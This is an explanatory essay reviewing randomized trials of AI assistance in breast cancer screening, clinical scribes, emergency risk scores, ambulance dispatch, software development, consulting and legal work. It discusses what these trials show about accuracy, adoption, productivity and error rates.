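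### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial of mammography in Sweden came closer to measuring a health benefit. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the trial, an AI system called Transpara, which analyses images and is not a language model, gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for them. Few of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided the work this way.

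Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported the results of the screening itself:

| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
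| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost no change in false alarms. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble, and a woman who has one detected is treated unnecessarily. The detection rate would rise even if all the additional cancers were harmless. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of those 23 were high-grade, which makes them more likely to become dangerous.

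The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, so if AI helps radiologists catch dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. The count also doesn't depend on what the AI or the radiologists flagged, because doctors find these cancers later by other means.

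After two years of follow-up, there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Lund University, which led the trial, describes this as 12% fewer in its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

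MASAI was designed as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 18%, which narrowly met that standard. The trial showed that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers. That is valuable where radiologists are scarce, even if AI doesn't prevent any interval cancers.

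Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and this increase was statistically significant. The calculation divides the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

two readers: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

But extra detections raise sensitivity even if none of them benefits the patient. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared without any reduction in interval cancers.

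Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Without AI, the rest of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, in which case AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis, or they might never have caused harm. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which fits earlier diagnosis but does not prove it. Results from the next round of screening would help show which explanation is right, because earlier diagnosis should leave fewer cancers for that round to find. Interval cancers are a better measure of health than detections, but a less direct one than deaths from breast cancer, which these results do not cover.

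### AI scribes

Some clinical AI is meant to help the clinician more than the patient. AI scribes record consultations and draft the notes that doctors would otherwise often write themselves. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. The trial lasted two months, from November 2024 to January 2025.

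Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Physicians with DAX spent 1.7% less, which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval from 9.4% less to 5.9% more). The two confidence intervals overlap a great deal, and physicians reported that the scribes performed similarly, so these results don't establish that Nabla is the better product.

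These figures are intention-to-treat effects, and physicians used DAX in about 34% of visits and Nabla in about 30%. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, and those visits were otherwise typical, it cut the time in each by roughly a third. But physicians may have chosen the visits where they expected a scribe to help most, so using it in every visit might not triple the benefit.

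Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes an observational study in which clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved the most time. Like the keen analysts, these clinicians may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Both scribes seemed to make work less exhausting. On a measure of burnout and working conditions that runs from 10 to 50, physicians improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla, relative to the control group. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, though the confidence interval for Nabla just included zero. These were secondary outcomes from surveys of physicians who knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm for a new tool may account for part of the improvement.

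A second trial, at the Wisconsin health system UW Health, supports the finding. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone starts without the AI and groups switch to it at different times in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that work exhaustion fell, as did documentation time, by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. UW Health's announcement, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, also emphasizes lower burnout and less time on notes.

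The risk to patients is that a scribe makes an error in a note and the doctor signs it. Physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average scores of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. They reported one mild adverse event. These survey answers include only the errors physicians noticed, and they don't show whether the scribes made more errors than physicians do when writing their own notes. Two months with 238 physicians is also too little to rule out rare but serious mistakes.

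### Accurate tools that clinicians don't follow

Physicians can also see accurate information and not act on it. The MARS-ED trial tested RISKINDEX, a score that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying within 31 days. According to the trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*, the score had already proved accurate in three other hospitals, and the researchers wanted to know how often it would change a treatment plan.

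ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a summary of the results on a medical education site, reports that a Dutch hospital trial randomized 1,303 emergency patients, and that physicians saw an AI risk score for about half of them. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the score ranked the one who died as higher-risk 84% of the time. The physicians' own intuition did so between 73% and 76% of the time, depending on the question they were asked. The score was higher than the physician expected for over a quarter of patients, but physicians changed their plan for only one of 644. Forty-five patients died in each group.

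The design may explain some of this, since physicians saw the score only after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. Physicians also can't tell what to do from a risk of death alone. If a patient is already in hospital and receiving the right treatment, learning that the risk is 20% rather than 10% may not call for any change in care.

Swedish ambulance dispatchers were much more willing to take advice. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested a model that compares low-priority patients when there are too few ambulances. Each time a dispatcher entered the waiting patients, the software randomly showed or hid which one had the highest risk score. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to that patient 81% of the time when they could see the score and 54% when they couldn't.

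Their decisions improved modestly. With the model, they sent the first ambulance to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have picked that patient 55.7% of the time. The improvement was barely statistically significant (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63), and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that a different random seed for filling in missing data could make it non-significant.

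Since this trial ran for almost four years, the researchers could also check whether dispatchers lost interest in the model. They found no statistically significant decline. But they estimated that the odds of following the model fell by 2% a month (with an interval from a 3% fall to a 0.1% rise), which would reduce the odds by about 60% over 46 months. The data therefore don't rule out a considerable decline. They also cover only the cases that dispatchers chose to enter, so a dispatcher who stopped opening the tool would not have shown up as a decline.

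Use can be low from the start, too. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o et al., 2026) found that Penda's clinicians used AI Consult in 47% of visits eight months after it was introduced. Some skipped it because they felt confident about the case. In the randomized trial, the checks ran automatically, so clinicians didn't have to open the tool, but they could still ignore its advice.

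### From accuracy to health

For advice from an AI system to improve a patient's health, the system has to be right about something the clinician would otherwise get wrong. The clinician then has to see the advice and act on it, and the new decision has to change what happens to the patient. The benefit shrinks at every step. Suppose a tool correctly identifies a mistake in 10% of visits, clinicians correct half of those mistakes, and one correction in 20 prevents a treatment failure. The tool then prevents

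0.10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025

failures per visit, or 2.5 per 1,000 visits. It improves 50 decisions per 1,000 visits, which is twenty times as many. A trial could easily detect the better decisions and have no realistic chance of detecting the better health.

The results look very different when the AI picks out a few patients who are in serious danger and whom doctors can treat. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports an older randomized trial in which an AI system read heart tracings and alerted doctors to high-risk patients. Those patients received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group, and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of the similar patients. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the researchers could not say exactly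 which changes in care had saved lives.

| Trial | Was the AI accurate? | Did clinicians use it? | Did decisions improve? | Did patients do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | Panel approved 92% of red alerts | Followed 20% of red alerts fully, 57% partly | Better ratings, little change in prescribing | No significant difference |
| MASAI, Sweden | Tested only with radiologists | Built into the screening process | More cancers found, fewer readings | Interval cancers not much worse, possibly fewer |
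| AI scribes, Lukac and colleagues | Occasional significant errors | In about 30% of visits | Not the aim; one scribe saved time | Not the aim; physicians less exhausted |
| RISKINDEX, Netherlands | More accurate than physicians | Saw it, rarely acted on it | One plan changed | Same number of deaths |
| Ambulance dispatch, Sweden | Modestly | In 81% of cases | Slightly | Not measured |
| Heart tracing alerts | Picked out patients at high risk | Gave those patients more care | More intensive care | Fewer cardiac deaths in the high-risk group |

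What is worth fixing depends on which step fails. A more accurate score would probably have achieved little in the Dutch emergency department, because physicians hardly acted on the one they had. In the ambulance trial, Spangler and colleagues estimate that following the model every time would have raised the share of correct choices from 68.3% to 72.2%. Persuading dispatchers to follow it would therefore have helped, but a better model might have helped more. At Penda, following every alert would not have helped a patient at risk of diabetes who never had the test.

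## Does AI make programmers faster?

Trials of AI assistance for programmers have produced opposite results, even though programming ought to be easier to study than medicine. Every change to a program leaves a dated record, and researchers don't have to wait for a patient to recover. The results differ partly because the trials tested different tools on different people and partly because "faster" can mean several things.

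In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues report a trial by METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. This slowdown does not describe current tools, and METR (2026) has since concluded that the tools of late 2025 probably did speed up such programmers. The trial still shows that programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed, because those who took part thought it had made them about 20% faster.

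### METR's trial in early 2025

METR recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, split into tasks of about two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The order matters because developers who already knew they would have AI might have listed different work.

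On the AI tasks, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They usually ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI. They recorded their screens, submitted the finished code to the project for review, and reported how long they had worked before and after the review. The total time includes fixing problems the reviewer found, so a developer gained little by submitting careless work quickly.

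The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The average time was 34% longer for the AI tasks, but these also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever variation remains. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^β is the ratio of the times with and without AI for tasks with the same forecast. It came out at 1.19, or 19% more time, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more.

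Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts for predictions, which were further off, at 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time they took.

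METR considered making this misjudgment its headline result, because the evidence for it was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero but is far from a 20% speedup.

### Why were the developers slower?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using the screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. These findings are at most suggestive because the study had so few developers.

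Three of the five supported explanations for the slowdown concern the projects. The code was large and complicated, the developers knew it very well, and much of what they knew was not written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model had no information about. The slowdown was larger on tasks familiar to the developer. AI seemed more useful on unfamiliar ones, and a developer who had never worked with a particular feature of the version-control system Git thought AI had saved three hours.

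The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. In the recordings of AI tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

The fifth explanation is overoptimism. Developers were free to stop using the AI, so the slowdown suggests that they didn't notice it or didn't mind. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may make it worth using even if it is slower, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

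Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 recorded no-AI tasks and didn't use it in about 16% of the recorded AI tasks. Both would normally make the measured effect smaller, so neither explains the slowdown. Misreported hours don't explain it either, because the slowdown on recorded tasks was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the times developers reported.

It is less clear whether developers did more work on the AI tasks. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, but the difference was not statistically significant, and longer code is not necessarily better. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

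### Objections to the trial

The trial had 246 tasks but only 16 developers. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reproduced the 19% estimate from the data METR released. Using a method suited to small numbers of developers, Lijo got a confidence interval from −0.2% to 42%, which just includes no effect. The trial is therefore fairly weak evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but much stronger evidence that it did not greatly speed them up.

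Lijo also points out that a percentage change in time can mean the change on a typical task or the change in total time. Suppose one task takes 1 hour without AI and 2 hours with it, while another takes 10 hours without AI and 6 with it. The ratios are 2 and 0.6, and their geometric mean is about 1.1, so AI seems to add 10% to the time for a typical task. But total time falls from 11 hours to 8, a saving of 27%. METR's equation estimates the change on a typical task. This matches the change in total time if the variation the equation leaves unexplained is the same with and without AI, but in METR's data the times varied somewhat more with AI. Lijo estimates a 24% increase in total hours, compared with 19% for the typical task.

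Neither average shows how often AI saved time, because each task was done either with AI or without it, not both. The data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

A common objection is that the developers needed more practice. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found little sign of improvement during the trial, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Including that developer lowers the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

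Critics of the statistics objected that developers received their assignments in batches, so they could still choose the order of their tasks after the randomization. If they did the no-AI tasks first, while they were fresh, the AI tasks would take longer for reasons unrelated to AI. What a developer learned on one task could also carry over to the next. Either problem would violate the equation's assumption that ε is unrelated to whether AI was available.

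Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of task order, though no developer reported choosing tasks this way. The confidence interval for the slowdown starts at 2%, so a small bias could account for the evidence of a slowdown. But if AI had cut times by 20%, task order would have had to make the AI tasks take about 50% longer to produce the observed result, which seems very unlikely.

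The critics also complained that the equation gives AI the same percentage effect for everyone. This is a smaller problem, because random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect even when individual effects vary, and other ways of calculating the average also showed a slowdown.

The developers knew their code unusually well, which limits where the result applies but does not make it wrong. Becker and colleagues say their findings are compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The result is also old. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before tools that can complete a whole task by themselves were widely used. METR tried to update the estimate later that year, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

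### Trials at Google, Microsoft and Accenture

Other randomized trials had found that programmers were more productive even with older tools. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues randomly assigned 96 Google software engineers to do the same task with or without three AI features (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The features completed code as the engineer typed, adjusted pasted code to fit its new place, and turned written instructions into code. The engineers had to add a message-logging service to ten existing files they had not seen before, and they finished when the code passed all its tests.

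Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without. After adjusting for seniority and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the time by 21%. The confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the adjusted result is not statistically significant, although the unadjusted difference was.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses much larger experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as people typed. The developers did their normal jobs, and the researchers counted their pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes submitted for review. Companies often treat a pull request as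 a unit of finished work.

Many developers with access didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and it took reminder emails months later to raise this to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the complier effect, which in its simplest form is

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / difference in the share using AI

Suppose 40% of the developers with access use Copilot, nobody in the control group does, and the group with access completes 10% more pull requests. If access makes no difference to those who ignore it, the effect on the users must be 10% / 0.4, or 25%. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the uncertainty by 2.5, which is one reason trials with thousands of developers can still produce imprecise estimates.

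The table puts the trials together. The intervals for Cui and colleagues follow from their standard errors.

| Trial | Unit of randomization | Outcome | Estimate with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 246 tasks by 16 developers | Time per task | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Google | 96 engineers | Time for one set task | 21% less | 40% less to 3% more |
| Microsoft | 1,746 developers, some individually and some by team | Pull requests per week | 27% more | 2% to 53% more |
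| Accenture | 320 developers | Pull requests per week | 18% more | 19% fewer to 55% more |
| Electronics manufacturer | Teams, with 3,054 developers in all | Pull requests per week | 54% more | 30% fewer to 138% more |
| Last three combined | | Pull requests per week | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |

The combined estimate gives more weight to more precise results, so nearly two-thirds of it comes from Microsoft, even though the electronics manufacturer had the most developers. Everyone at the manufacturer got access within about six weeks, which left little time to compare those who had it with those who didn't. Cui and colleagues left out a second Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

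More pull requests would not be worth having if the code were worse. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which is mildly encouraging. At Accenture, however, the success rate for compiling code fell by about 17%.

Averaging METR's slowdown with these gains would be a mistake because the trials tested different kinds of work. Copilot users at Microsoft did their usual work, Google's engineers worked on the same unfamiliar code, and METR's developers worked on projects they had known for years. Experience could explain part of the difference, since Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. But at Google, more senior engineers seemed to benefit more, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

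*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools 16 comparisons of programming with and without AI. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58), but results varied widely between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.6 and 1.2. The average is therefore of little use for predicting the effect in a particular company.

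### Time, code changes and releases

Even for one tool in one company, the answer can depend on what researchers measure. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs to write a change, and she submits twice as many. Her colleagues were already reviewing as many changes as they could, so the extra ones wait in a queue. A trial that measures time per task would show that AI makes her twice as fast, and one that counts submitted changes would show that her output has doubled, even though the company releases no more software than before.

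Each measure also has a weakness. Time per task works well when researchers fix the list of tasks in advance, as METR did, but it misses useful work that nobody would have attempted without AI. Counting pull requests captures that work, but developers can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Releases are closer to what users receive, but they are rare, and one release may contain a single correction or a year's work.

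Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared several of these measures for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects. They used a matched event study rather than a randomized trial. They identified the week each developer adopted an AI tool, tracked the change in that person's activity, and subtracted the change for a similar developer active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately, which would contaminate the comparison.

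The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

| Measure | Activity relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Depending on the measure, AI increased these developers' output by a factor of 17 or by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are not very good, or users need longer to find them.

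Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. How much extra code can help depends on how easily it substitutes for that effort, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, an unlimited supply from the earlier stage multiplies the next stage's output by at most

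(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. If θ were one half, an infinite amount of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 26%, unless AI also took over some of the human work there.

The bottleneck explanation is plausible, but the data don't prove it. Developers might be putting more into each release, which a count of releases would miss. Adopters may also differ from the people they are matched with. Someone might start using an AI agent because a busy period is coming, and the estimated effect of AI would then include work that was going to happen anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to two coding tools without AI, and found very small effects. Still, their estimate for autocomplete is about 40% more commits, whereas the randomized experiments by Cui and colleagues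 gave 14%, with a confidence interval from −6% to 33%. This gap is a reason for caution, though it doesn't show that the larger figure is wrong, because the two studies average over developers differently.

A measure can also become less reliable once a company rewards it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at a firm that ordered them to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. The number nearly doubled, and AI adoption explains part of the increase. Reviewers wrote more comments on each pull request after the order. The study was not a randomized trial either, and because everyone knew what the firm was counting, some of the increase may come from smaller pull requests.

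### Why self-reported speed is weak evidence

Asking programmers how much AI helps is much cheaper than running a trial, but they have to guess the answer. A programmer who finishes a task in 90 minutes with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. The developers in METR's trial guessed wrong by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done similar tasks both ways and written down their times.

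In a survey from early 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

The two numbers can differ and both be correct. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. She works ten times as fast on that chart, but without AI she would have made a simple one in half an hour, and it would have been almost as useful. People who use AI shift towards tasks like this, where it saves the most time, so the speedup on the tasks they now do is larger than the gain in what they achieve.

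The reports of value may also be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were overstating their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also do different work. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

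The survey suggests that people see AI as increasingly useful. The median estimate of the gain in value was 2 times for March 2026, compared with 1.3 times for March 2025. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and it covers the same spring in which METR timed 16 developers and found that they were slower with AI. The respondents were mostly different people doing different work, so they may have been right about themselves, but a survey alone can't show whether they were.

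## Do errors fall or change in kind in consulting, law and research?

Finishing faster is only useful if the work is still good. Programmers can test code by running it, but there is no equivalent test for a consultant's report or a legal memo, so trials in these fields usually rely on graders to score the work. That score can rise while the most damaging mistakes become more common, because AI may remove some kinds of error and add others. For example, a report written with AI might leave out fewer relevant facts but contain more false statements that are confidently worded.

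Suppose a firm counts every error in 100 reports written without AI and 100 written with it. It also estimates how much harm each kind of error does, with a slip such as a misspelled name counting as 1.

| Kind of error | Cost of each | Number without AI | Number with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 1 | 120 | 50 |
| Relevant fact left out | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| False statement that affects the advice | 50 | 10 | 20 |
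| All errors | | 190 | 100 |
| Total cost | | 920 | 1,200 |

AI nearly halves the number of errors but raises their total cost by 30%. The AI reports are cleaner and more complete, so a grader who marks overall quality would probably prefer them and might easily miss one extra false statement in every ten reports.

Whether the AI reports are better depends on how much more harm a false statement does than a slip. If it does w times as much, the total harm is 420 + 10w without AI and 200 + 20w with it. These are equal when w is 22, so a firm that thinks w is lower should prefer the AI reports.

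### Persuasive mistakes

A trial of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found that AI could make work more persuasive and less accurate at the same time (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). The paper wasn't published in a journal until 2026, but the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in spring 2023, so the results don't describe current models.

The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting it. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The average grade out of 10 was 4.4 without AI,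 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the guide. Graders marked only the questions consultants answered, so a missing answer lowered the completion rate but not the grade.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that pointed to a different answer. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and the material.

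| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The graders who scored coherence and persuasiveness did not know the correct answer. If BCG had collected only their ratings, it would have concluded that GPT-4 improved the work. Even wrong recommendations made with GPT-4 scored about 7, while correct recommendations from consultants without AI scored about 6. Part of that difference may be because some capable consultants who would have been right on their own were presumably wrong with GPT-4. Either way, a manager reading the reports could no longer rely much on good writing as a sign of good analysis.

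The prompting guide raised grades slightly on the shoe tasks. On the brand task, consultants with the guide were right less often than those with only GPT-4, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They also finished sooner, so the guide may have encouraged them to rely more on GPT-4.

These results don't show how often AI harms consulting work, because the trial had only one task of this kind and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would fail. A newer model might solve it easily. But consultants working in their own field, with bonuses at stake, did not recognize that GPT-4 was unsuited to the task. A trial that included only tasks like the shoe project would not have revealed this problem.

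### Invented sources

In legal work, language models sometimes invent court cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. That count can't show whether AI makes legal work worse overall, because it leaves out the filings AI improved and the mistakes lawyers make without it.

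*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomized trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, tested two tools on law students. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in 2024 that reasons through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research product that retrieves relevant legal texts and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to tie the answer to real sources.

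In the trial described in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025), 127 students each completed six tasks, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The researchers randomized which tool went with which task. The tasks included a client email, a legal memo, a contract and the analysis of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Graders scored accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism separately.

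The table's figures come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), except the control group's count of inventions, which comes from *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release by vLex, the company that makes Vincent AI.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four tasks that improved | Baseline | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher |
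| Time, on the five tasks that became faster | Baseline | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
| Invented material, all tasks | 4 | 3 | 11 |

o1-preview raised quality the most, but the work done with it also contained the most made-up material. The separate scores help explain this. Both tools made the work clearer, better organized and more professional, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. LawNext reports mixed evidence on accuracy, though o1-preview did make students more accurate on the complaint. They had everything they needed for that task in a single document, so they had less reason to look for cases that might not exist. Neither tool improved the quality of the contract, a non-disclosure agreement.

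The counts of inventions are too small to support firm conclusions. Students produced about 254 pieces of work in each condition. If o1-preview made no difference to the rate of inventions, 15 inventions would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that the inventions are independent. If several occurred in one memo, chance would be a likelier explanation. vLex advertised that Vincent AI hallucinated less than the students did, but a difference between 3 and 4 inventions is no evidence of that.

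Still, without the control group's count, readers would naturally blame Vincent AI for all three of the inventions in its condition.

Schwarcz and colleagues also report that productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), Schwarcz gives the range as 50% to 130%. These figures can't reflect speed alone, since cutting time by 28% raises output per hour by only 39%. They evidently combine speed with quality, so they are even less informative about errors. A judge may sanction a lawyer for filing a memo that cites one invented case, but that error would barely change the productivity measure if the rest of the memo were excellent.

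The trial does show improvement over older tools. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. However, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In another evaluation, commercial legal research tools that used retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. These error rates are for AI systems alone, and a careful lawyer would catch some of the errors.

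### Missed defects

People make many errors because they have too much to read, and AI may help most with those. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the other side without a trial. The court is supposed to check first that the claim meets the legal requirements, but attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend an average of four minutes on each case file, which has about 55 pages.

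Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which that court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the company suing should have corrected first.

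The researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement with language models and highlights the supporting passages in the original files. They tested it in a randomized trial with 66 law students. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching through long documents, where the assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

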